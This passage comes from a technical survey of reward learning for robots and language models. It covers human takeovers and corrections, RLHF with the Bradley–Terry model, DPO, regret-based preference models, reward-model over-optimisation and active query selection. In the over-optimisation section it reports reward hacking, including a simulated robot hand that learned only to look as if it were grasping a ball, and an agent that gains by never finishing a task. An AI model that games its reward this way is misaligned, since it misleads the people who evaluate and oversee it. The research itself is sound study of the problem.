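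(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

where âᵢ is the predicted human action in dimension i, σᵢ is the spread of the corrections there, and D is the number of dimensions. Suppose the cup robot's owner always lifts the cup to the same height near the laptop but swings it sideways by different amounts. The limit then holds the robot close to that height and leaves it free to find the best sideways movement from the reward. Being off by 0.1 adds 1 to the sum in a dimension with a spread of 0.1, but only 0.11 in one with a spread of 0.3. On the phone-charging task, the spread really did vary about threefold between joints. The input is direct because the corrections enter the policy's own update, even though the policy doesn't aim to reproduce them.

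Each method had 90 robot episodes per real task and 45 in simulation. For BEE, about 20 of these were corrections recorded in advance. The comparison included two other methods that build on an unchanged model. DSRL searches over the random noise that the model starts from and takes no human input. RLT learns adjustments as BEE does, but when a person intervenes, it replaces the model's proposal with the person's action. In the table, success is measured over 60 trials per task, and human control is the share of training steps that the operator took over.

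| Task | Starting policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth on a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
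| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

The snack packet is the most convincing case, because the starting policy never succeeded, yet the operator needed to control only 17% of the steps. The averages make BEE look a little better than it is. On the charger and cloth tasks, success counts only the final, delicate phase. Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild RLT because no public code existed, and with about three times as much robot data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger. HIL-SERL scored zero on the two tasks where they tried it, even with the operator in control more than 90% of the time, but it had to learn its policy from scratch in a few dozen episodes. The 90 episodes were also in addition to the 200 to 900 demonstrations used to train each starting policy.

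*ROVE*, from June 2026, separates the operator's good actions from the clumsy ones. It divides each corrected episode into the robot's own run, an adaptation stage in which the operator is still getting used to the robot's pose, and a recovery stage. The method subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 for a failure. It also subtracts 500 points when the adaptation stage ends. Because that penalty comes after the robot's failing run and the adaptation stage, the steps in both get low values, while those in the recovery stage do not.

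The value function gives a weight of 0.7 to results better than its estimate and 0.3 to worse ones, which biases it toward good outcomes. If the same state leads to returns of −100 and −300 equally often, an ordinary average is −200, but this estimate is −160. Bad recoveries therefore lower the estimate less when good ones were also possible. The software then marks the 30% of short action sequences with the highest advantages as good and the rest as bad. The policy learns to produce both kinds on request, and at run time the software steers it toward the good ones.

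| Task | Demonstrations | Added episodes, three rounds | Time under human control | Success over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a whiteboard | 225 | 232 | 25.5% | 45% → 80% |
| Put bread in a toaster | 220 | 270 | 4.5% | 56.7% → 86.7% |

The figure for human control in the toaster task is low partly because operators let the robot try three to five times before stepping in. For each task, the value function also learned from 180 videos of people succeeding and failing at it.

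ROVE's closest predecessor, a 2025 method called RECAP, also trains a value function on the robot's experience but labels everything after the adaptation stage as good. Given the same robot data, ROVE beat RECAP on average. There is less evidence for where to put the 500-point penalty. Moving it to the start of the takeover, with everything else unchanged, lowered the success rate on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, but that is a difference of only three successes in 20 trials.

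### Inferring the reason for a takeover

A takeover can also be evidence about the reward. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person takes over and also says why, for instance "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the recording and the explanation into a small program with a condition for when the rule applies and a cost for breaking it. The software then checks that the cost was higher just before the takeover than during it, and has the model revise the program if it wasn't. The person's input affects the robot indirectly at run time, when the unchanged policy proposes several movements and the software picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

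On a simulated task with a coffee mug, eight corrections were enough for 84% success in 25 new arrangements of the scene. A version of HG-DAgger given at least as many corrections reached 28%. Copying the corrections raised success by 40% across three tasks when the robot started from exactly the scene in which the person had corrected it, but the gain didn't carry over once objects moved. Bahety and colleagues also used a single correction about a steam handle, then steered the robot toward the handle in ten new scenes. The resulting rule triggered and prevented the collision every time.

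The method can express only rules about where things are, so it can't represent how hard to grip the cup. It also depends on the camera finding the right objects, and it can't help if none of the policy's proposed movements would avoid the mistake.

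## Learning a reward from comparisons

Hardly anyone could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts came closer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught the robot to backflip from 900 such judgements, collected in less than an hour. Their method learns a reward model from the judgements and uses it to train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two groups independently introduced the idea in 2011, and Christiano and colleagues later made it work with deep neural networks.

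### The loop

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm updates its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit the answers, leaving out every "can't tell".

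The three processes run asynchronously, so the agent can practise for far longer than anyone could watch. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

The reward model gives each step a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of those numbers over two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the choice formula given earlier, with two options and β = 1. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

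To fit the reward model, the software minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ [ μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂ ]

Here μ₁ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, μ₂ is the reverse, and both are ½ for a tie. For a clear choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice.

As before, the formula gives the cup robot's long route a probability of 0.95 if w is 5, but a reward model that starts at w = 0 gives it only 0.12. When the owner picks the long route, the slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.12), and a gradient step of size 1 raises w to about 0.88. Each time the robot asks again and gets the same answer, w rises further, first to 1.63 and then to 2.22. It passes 5 on the 24th repeat and reaches about 8.9 after a thousand. With more repeats, w would keep rising without limit, because a higher w always makes the owner's answer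 a little more probable.

Asking varied questions stops w from climbing. Suppose the owner accepts a detour that adds four steps but refuses one that adds six. The first answer pushes w up, the second pushes it down, and the two balance at exactly 5. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also stops the climb. With a penalty of 0.05w², a robot that trains repeatedly on its single answer settles at a w of about 2.9, though that value depends more on the penalty than on the owner's preferences. Christiano and colleagues held back about a third of the answers and adjusted the strength of their penalty to keep the loss on those answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

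People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the choice is obvious. Under the plain formula, a mistake on two clips that differ by 10 points has a probability of about 0.005%, so training will distort the reward model to fit it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. A random answer picks either clip with equal probability, so the prediction becomes 0.9P₁ + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%.

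The last adjustment is to the reward's level and scale. Clips have equal lengths, so adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, and the answers can't determine the reward's overall level. Before the agent learns from the rewards, the software shifts them to an average of zero and scales them to a constant spread. The shift is harmless if every run lasts equally long. But if the cup robot's −1 per step became +1, it would earn more by wandering around the kitchen than by delivering the coffee and ending the run. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from all their tasks, although they did so because the agent can learn from an ending that it has done something wrong, even without human feedback.

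### The 2017 experiments

For tasks with a known reward, the researchers hid it from the agent and used it only to measure success. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and typically answered each question in three to five seconds. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually close to an agent trained on the true reward |
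| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most, but often below the true reward |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of labelling |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Worked for much of each run |

Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with software that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these labels per robot task, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also reinforced behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on the software's labels never matched those trained on the true reward.

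Human labels were usually a little less useful than the software's labels. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and their agent beat one that learned from the real score with the same algorithm. Each result with human labels comes from a single run. The authors answered the queries themselves for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours, so the backflip is weaker evidence about novices than the Atari results.

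On the robot tasks, the agent also learned much more from comparisons than from exact scores for the same clips. The scores varied so widely in size that they were hard for the reward model to predict. On Atari, where the software kept little more than the sign of each score, neither kind of label was consistently better.

### Language models, with and without a reward model

The method became standard for chatbots after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. The state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole response. A language model first learns to copy responses that people have written. People then compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt, and a second language model, altered to output a single score, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the policy π is trained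 to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the score of response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the model from the first stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π/π₀), so it is zero for an unchanged policy. The number τ sets the price of moving away.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which appeared in 2023, leaves out the reward model. The best policy for the objective above makes each response's probability proportional to π₀ exp(r/τ). Solving for the reward gives r = τ log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that constant, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a person prefers response y to response z, the loss is

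−log σ( τ log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − τ log[π(z)/π₀(z)] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The person's answer now enters the policy's own update, which makes it a direct input. The price is that there is no separate reward model to inspect. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can test a reward model on its own, and that an agent can use one to learn from experience that nobody has labelled.

By 2026, human comparisons were one of several training signals. Liu and colleagues also cover training on comparisons made by another AI model and on "verifiable" rewards, where software can check the result.

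DPO is harder to use on robots. According to *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), such methods assume either a single choice or actions whose results are certain, and they need both behaviours to start from the same state. The paper's method, from August 2026, compares short segments from anywhere in a run. Several evaluators judge each pair, and the software converts the share of votes into a difference in return. If 95% prefer one segment, for example, the difference is about 3 points. Training then makes the policy more or less likely to take a segment's actions, in proportion to that difference. The method beat an online version of DPO and two other algorithms in most tests with simulated robots and language models, with a larger lead on longer tasks. However, it needs many votes per pair, and a unanimous vote converts to an infinite difference, so one owner answering each question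 once couldn't supply the votes the formula requires.

### Comparing whole groups of behaviours

A person who answers hundreds of pairwise questions cannot choose what to compare. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that shows all sampled behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups, moves any misplaced clips, and says which group is better. From groups of four and seven clips, the software draws seven pairs as training data. An earlier system used all 28 possible pairs, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the policies often got stuck.

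Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this interface and the ordinary one, for 21 minutes each, to teach the one-legged robot to hop forward.

| Measure | Single pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given in the same time | – | 87% more |
| Answers that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average final reward | 648 | 1,043 |

The difference in final reward wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more useful but more demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round.

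They also simulated users on six tasks, where exploring the chart and comparing groups raised normalised returns by 69% over comparing single pairs. Part of the gain came from having more labels. When every method got the same number of labels, the advantage over single pairs was no longer significant, and groups that the software picked did worse than single pairs. The simulated explorer also knew each clip's true return, which no real person would know, and used it to spread its comparisons evenly from bad to good.

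### Summed reward or regret

In the reward model, people judge each clip by adding up the reward inside it and ignore what comes next. Suppose w is 5 and the cup robot's owner compares two clips. In one, the robot takes the first two steps of the long route. In the other, it takes one step forward and one step back. Each clip loses 2 points, so the model predicts that the owner is equally likely to choose either, but most owners would surely choose the first.

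Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

V\* and Q\* are the values under the best policy. If each action has only one possible result and γ = 1, a clip's regret is the value at its start minus the sum of its reward and the value at its end. The regret is 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0 for the clip that makes progress and 4 − (−2 + 4) = 2 for the clip that goes nowhere. Replacing the summed reward with the negative of the regret in the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip an 88% chance of being preferred. The two models agree on complete runs from the same start, so the 95% for the long route still holds.

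Answers based on regret can also reveal more than answers based on summed reward. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10, and a safe option is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is above 10. A person who judges outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss whether the win is 9 or 11, so their answers don't show whether to take the gamble. A person who judges by regret prefers the better decision, even when the gamble happens to lose. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers always lead to a reward whose best policies are the right ones. They show that answers based on summed reward can fail to do this in cases like the gamble, and also when runs can end at different times, because the answers don't determine the reward's overall level.

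Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having participants compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Everyone first learned what each event was worth in dollars. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which means that they typically gave the participants' actual choices a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret was better, but neither model predicted people well. Both models led to nearly perfect driving when there were plenty of answers, and regret did so more often when there were few. These results come from one small task whose rewards the participants had just been taught.

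Regret also has drawbacks. The algorithm needs the best policy's values for every reward it considers, and Knox and colleagues could only approximate them. Assmus and colleagues object that the person may not know the best policy either. In their model, people add up the reward in the clip and then estimate how well the agent they are watching would do afterward.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge clips by regret but the software fits their answers as if they judged by summed reward, as most software does. The values that best fit the answers are then advantages, which are zero for each best action and negative for the rest. In a kitchen where actions have no random effects, these advantages equal the true reward plus a potential-based bonus with V\* as the potential, so the robot should still learn the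 right route, and quickly. However, comparisons of equal-length clips can't show whether all the values are too high by the same amount. A step forward and a step back should lose the cup robot 2 points in total, but if the learned values are more than 1 point per step too high, the pair earns points and the robot gains by never finishing. The bonus is also specific to one kitchen layout, so it will mislead the robot once the laptop moves.

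Another approach is to change how people make comparisons. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, which is close to asking them to judge by summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that people can be influenced to follow the preference model that the algorithm assumes. Comparing complete runs avoids the mismatch but makes it harder to tell which steps led to the preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete runs in its simulations. The question also matters for chatbots. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by where it is likely to lead.

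### When the policy outruns the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have compared. Suppose every clip shows the cup robot at the kitchen table, where keeping farther from the laptop was always better. The reward model may learn to reward distance itself, and the policy with the highest score would then carry the coffee out of the front door. This problem is called over-optimisation. Beyond some point, training finds behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, and the real result gets worse as predicted reward rises.

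Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, even while the proxy score was still rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

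d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

d (α − β d) for best-of-n

In best-of-n, the chatbot writes n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without any training. α measures the early improvement and β the later damage. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it on values up to 60,000.

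Larger proxies and more labels reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the damage also occurs in DPO and its relatives, which have no separate reward model, and that it fits the same curve when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

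How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons stand behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, s the spread in quality among possible responses, and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise this limit. Extra labels raise the limit only slowly because of the logarithm. Doubling the limit set by the data requires raising M to roughly its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

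Aouad and colleagues then trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the best gold score with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

All these experiments use a model's judgement as the truth. When real people provide the labels, the labels can be wrong in a way that the agent learns to exploit. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand from the 2017 project that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even a reward model that predicted the labels perfectly would have rewarded that behaviour.

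### Collecting labels during training

The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes someone chose the comparisons in advance. But a person who keeps labelling can judge new behaviour as it appears. If the cup robot starts heading for the front door, the owner sees a clip of this and prefers almost any other behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The early clips came from an agent too weak to show what good play looks like, so the reward model captured only part of the goal.

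Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much repeated labelling helps. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, with a new reward model each round, the gold score should rise by β d log k. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

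In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds on a small chatbot, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never fully disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than the other ways of combining the data. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, though it discarded what the policy had learned. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

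The first reward model still needs labels from the start of training. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons using behavior from an untrained agent. They collected the rest during training at a decreasing rate, which had halved after two million steps.

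## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Christiano and colleagues had their software consider about ten pairs of clips for every pair that people judged. A rule called an acquisition function scores such candidate pairs, and the agent asks about the one with the highest score.

Choosing comparisons well matters because each answer conveys little information. An answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin, so it takes at least three answers to single out one of eight equally likely values of w. Most pairs provide much less than one bit. If the cup robot picks two routes at random, they may both avoid the laptop or both pass it once. Either way the penalty cancels, and the answer carries no information about w.

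### Scoring a single question

Christiano and colleagues used **disagreement**. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write the score as

p (1 − p)

where p is the share of models that predict a win for the first clip. An even split scores 0.25, the maximum, and a unanimous vote scores zero. The rule is cheap, but a vote hides how sure each model is. Suppose one model puts w at 1.9 and another at 2.1. They disagree about the short and long routes, so the question gets the maximum score. But the two routes tie at w = 2, so the owner's answer would be close to a coin toss under either model and would carry about 0.002 bits.

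**Volume removal** starts from a probability for every reward function the robot considers possible. When an answer arrives, the robot multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance of that answer under that reward. The total shrinks, and the rule picks the question with the largest expected shrinkage. That is the question with the highest value of

1 − Σ P(q)²

where P(q) is the robot's overall probability for answer q. With two options the score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the robot has no idea what the person will say. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that comparing a trajectory with itself always reaches the maximum. The person has to pick one of two identical clips, so the answer is perfectly unpredictable and also worthless.

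**Information gain** corrects this by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the person:

I = H(P) − E[ H(P_w) ]

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if w were known, averaged over the robot's probability distribution for w.

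In the earlier example, where w is equally likely to be 0 or 5, the owner picks the long route over the short one with a probability of 12% if w is 0 and 95% if it is 5. The average is 54%, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is almost 1 bit. If the robot knew w, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.53 bits for w = 0 and 0.28 bits for w = 5, an average of 0.40. The answer is therefore expected to give the robot about 0.60 bits of information about w. The answer "long" would raise the probability of w = 5 to 0.89, as before, and "short" would raise the probability of w = 0 to 0.95.

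The table lists scores for this question and three others. The scores in the disagreement column are based on two assumed reward models, one with w = 0 and one with w = 5.

| Question | Picks the first route if w = 0 | Picks the first route if w = 5 | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, or short route | 12% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.4974 | 0.60 bits |
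| A detour, or a route four steps shorter with two steps beside the laptop | 2% | 99.8% | 0.25 | 0.4999 | 0.92 bits |
| Long route, or one two steps longer that also avoids the laptop | 88% | 88% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0 |
| Long route, or the same route again | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5000 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the last question highest, although the top scores differ only slightly. Information gain picks the second question, which exaggerates the trade-off between steps and laptop so that the owner will have a clear opinion whatever w is. Information gain tends to produce easy questions because its second term lowers the score of any question on which the person would hesitate.

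Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned only that its owner likes to merge at 20 to 30 miles per hour. Asking the owner to compare 24.9 and 25.1 mph would split that range in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

User studies also compared information gain with volume removal. Fifteen participants answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, information gain also gave them fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from it. An "about equal" button stops volume removal from choosing identical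 clips, but in simulation the robot still learned faster from information gain when the button was available.

Information gain also provides a stopping rule. If the burden of answering each question is measured in bits too, the robot should stop when no question's expected information gain exceeds its burden. In the example, asking about the same two routes again would yield 0.28 bits after the answer "long" and 0.12 after "short". If those were the only routes and the owner's time were valued at 0.3 bits per question, the robot should ask once. That value is hard to set because people don't naturally measure their time in bits.

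### Ignoring differences that don't change behaviour

Information gain gives equal weight to every bit about the reward, including bits that will never affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 20% to w = 0 and 40% each to w = 5 and w = 50. Suppose also that no detour in the house adds more than four steps, so values of 5 and 50 produce the same routes. A question about an imaginary detour of 20 extra steps would yield 0.97 bits, because it separates 50 from the other two values. The question about the short and long routes would yield only 0.50 bits. A robot that maximizes information gain would therefore ask about the imaginary detour, even though the answer may leave it unsure whether to avoid the laptop.

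Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two rewards agree, and the robot asks the question with the highest value of

Σ E[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | w) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers q, and w and w′ are independent draws from the robot's current probabilities. The result is the expected agreement between two rewards drawn after the answer arrives. In the example, let f be 1 if two rewards choose the same routes in this house and 0 otherwise. Expected agreement is 0.68 before any question, 0.92 after the question about the short and long routes, and 0.73 after the one about the imaginary detour.

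An earlier rule, maximum regret, picks the two plausible reward functions for which acting on the wrong one would lose the most reward, and shows the person the best trajectory for each. The robot has to work out the best trajectory for every reward function it considers, whereas the rule from Ellis and colleagues only requires it to evaluate f.

The tests of the new rule involved learning a reward in one setting and using it in another. In one test, a simulated arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm then used the learned reward. In another, the software learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied what it learned to a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain in both, and in a synthetic test with 15 features. However, all the answers came from simulated people, and the designer has to know in advance where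 the reward will be used.

### Asking several questions at once

All these rules look only one answer ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. Choosing each question can still be slow. In another study by Bıyık and colleagues, participants waited about 45 seconds for each question, and several complained.

A robot can save time by choosing ten questions at once, which also lets several people answer them in parallel. But the ten questions with the highest individual scores are likely to be nearly identical. The cup robot might ask about the short and long routes ten times with slightly different steering. Checking every possible batch isn't feasible either, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick 10 questions from 200.

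Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, compare several shortcuts. A simple one, successive elimination, finds the two most similar questions in the pool, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two questions worth I₁ and I₂ bits, the score in its basic form is

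I₁² I₂² (1 − s²)

where s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two near copies worth 0.60 bits each, with s = 0.99, score 0.003. Replacing one of them with a quite different question worth only 0.30 bits, with s = 0.1, raises the score to 0.032. For larger batches, the software computes a determinant and adds questions one at a time.

The determinantal method learned fastest of the batch methods on four of five simulated tasks, and successive elimination was fastest on the fifth. Taking the top ten questions was generally the worst option. Choosing questions in batches took about 3 seconds per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when choosing one at a time. Some of that saving arose because the batch methods picked from 500,000 ready-made pairs, while the one-at-a-time method designed each pair from scratch. Over the first four minutes, the determinantal method also clearly beat random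 questions. The rewards in these experiments were weighted sums of a few known features, which makes the robot's uncertainty easy to represent.

### Keeping track of uncertainty in a neural network

A neural reward model may have thousands of weights or many more, and computing information gain requires a sample of plausible values for all of them. An ensemble provides a few such samples, but this requires training several networks after every answer.

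Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, published a cheaper method, PreferenceEKF, in September 2026. It starts by training one network briefly on a small set of answers and recording how the weights move. From those movements it constructs 200 directions in which the weights may still change:

θ = θ₀ + A z

Here θ is the full list of weights, θ₀ is their values after the brief training, A is the fixed set of directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The method represents uncertainty about z as a bell-shaped distribution. It updates this distribution after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. A full table of how the uncertainties are related has 40,000 entries for z, compared with 25 million for all the weights in a 5,000-weight network. The software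 can then draw 100 values of z, turn each into a complete reward model, and compute the information gain of any question.

In tests on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method ran about five times as fast as an ensemble and predicted held-out answers at least as well. It is faster partly because it learns from only the newest answer, while the other methods retrain on all the answers. Zhou and Biyik designed it for a single trainer, since one bell curve can't represent two people with opposite tastes. They haven't tested it on reward models the size of a large language model.

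They also compared acquisition functions across five ways of representing uncertainty. Information gain was the only one that did at least as well as random choice with all five. Shin and colleagues, who drew their questions from recordings of earlier behaviour, found that disagreement within an ensemble worked best. Information gain has the better theoretical case, but its practical advantage depends on how well the software estimates uncertainty.

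Better predictions of a person's answers don't guarantee better behaviour, either. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods performed similarly. Shin and colleagues offer one possible reason. They found that in many tasks from the same family of benchmarks, a constant reward produced policies about as good as the true reward did, so those tasks can't show which reward model is better.

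### Does active choice beat random choice?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used simulated answers to compare their disagreement rule with choosing questions at random. On some tasks the rule made performance worse. They called it a crude approximation and would have preferred to score each question by the expected value of the information in its answer.

Two papers from the spring of 2026 reached opposite conclusions about language models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, from March, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared rules for choosing which two answers to send to an automated judge. They used the resulting comparisons to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below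 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that might be the best (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
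| Apparent best against apparent worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Small model against large model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With the two rules that favor large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better fine-tuning results than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full set of random pairs.

These gains probably don't come from resolving uncertainty. Choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse for fine-tuning than choosing at random. The best fine-tuning result came from a rule that requires no preference judgments. It pairs an answer from a small model with one from a much larger model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. This rule produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, but it suggests that DPO benefits most from a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

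Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the reverse. They want the reward model to get the winner right in every pair, so they ask about close calls. The winner is already clear if the plausible values for the difference in reward between two answers run from 1 to 5, but not if they run from −0.2 to 0.3, even though that range is much narrower. Asking about close calls is reasonable when small differences matter, but each one may need many labels because people will answer it inconsistently.

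*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) tested active choice on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The model under training wrote all the candidate answers, and automated judges compared them. The active rule picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the reward implied by DPO. It had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long as with random choice.

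Active choice did help in one case, the small model Gemma-2B, where training on random pairs sometimes caused a collapse in general ability. With random pairs, the model's average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and results varied widely between runs. With active choice, the average changed by less than half a point.

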